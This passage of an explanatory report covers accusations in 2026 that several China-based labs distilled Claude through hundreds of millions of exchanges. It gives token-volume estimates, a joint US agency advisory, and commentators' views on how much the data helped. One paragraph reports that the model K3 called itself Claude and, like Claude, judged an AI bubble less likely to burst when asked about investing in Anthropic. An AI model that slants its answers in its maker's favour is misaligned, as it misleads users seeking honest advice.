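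In Interconnects, Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's share of the exchanges with Claude as negligible but took Moonshot's and MiniMax's seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two labs would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, while Lambert's own team used a 20-billion-token dataset of this general kind for its Olmo 3 model. Data on that scale from Claude could noticeably improve a model, but Lambert didn't consider it crucial. In large-scale RL, a model has to learn from its own attempts, which Claude's answers can't replace, and producing those attempts uses most of the compute.

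The accusations grew in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also named Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The American agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven labs that month and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. That is nine times the volume of February's campaigns, which makes it harder to dismiss distillation as a sideline. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation improved the models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

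K3 shows some signs of Claude's influence. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found that it identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when asked about investing in Anthropic. Text by Claude is common online, so a model could pick up some of this without deliberate distillation, but Mowshowitz was confident that Moonshot had distilled Claude.

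There is no known response from Teortaxes to Anthropic's accusation. Latent Space's round-up for that day links to Teortaxes's posts on other subjects, including ByteDance's research on reasoning. In the July exchange with Leech, Teortaxes challenged the dismissal of autoresearch but not the 15% figure for distillation. Teortaxes may have agreed with the figure, or may just have been more interested in autoresearch.
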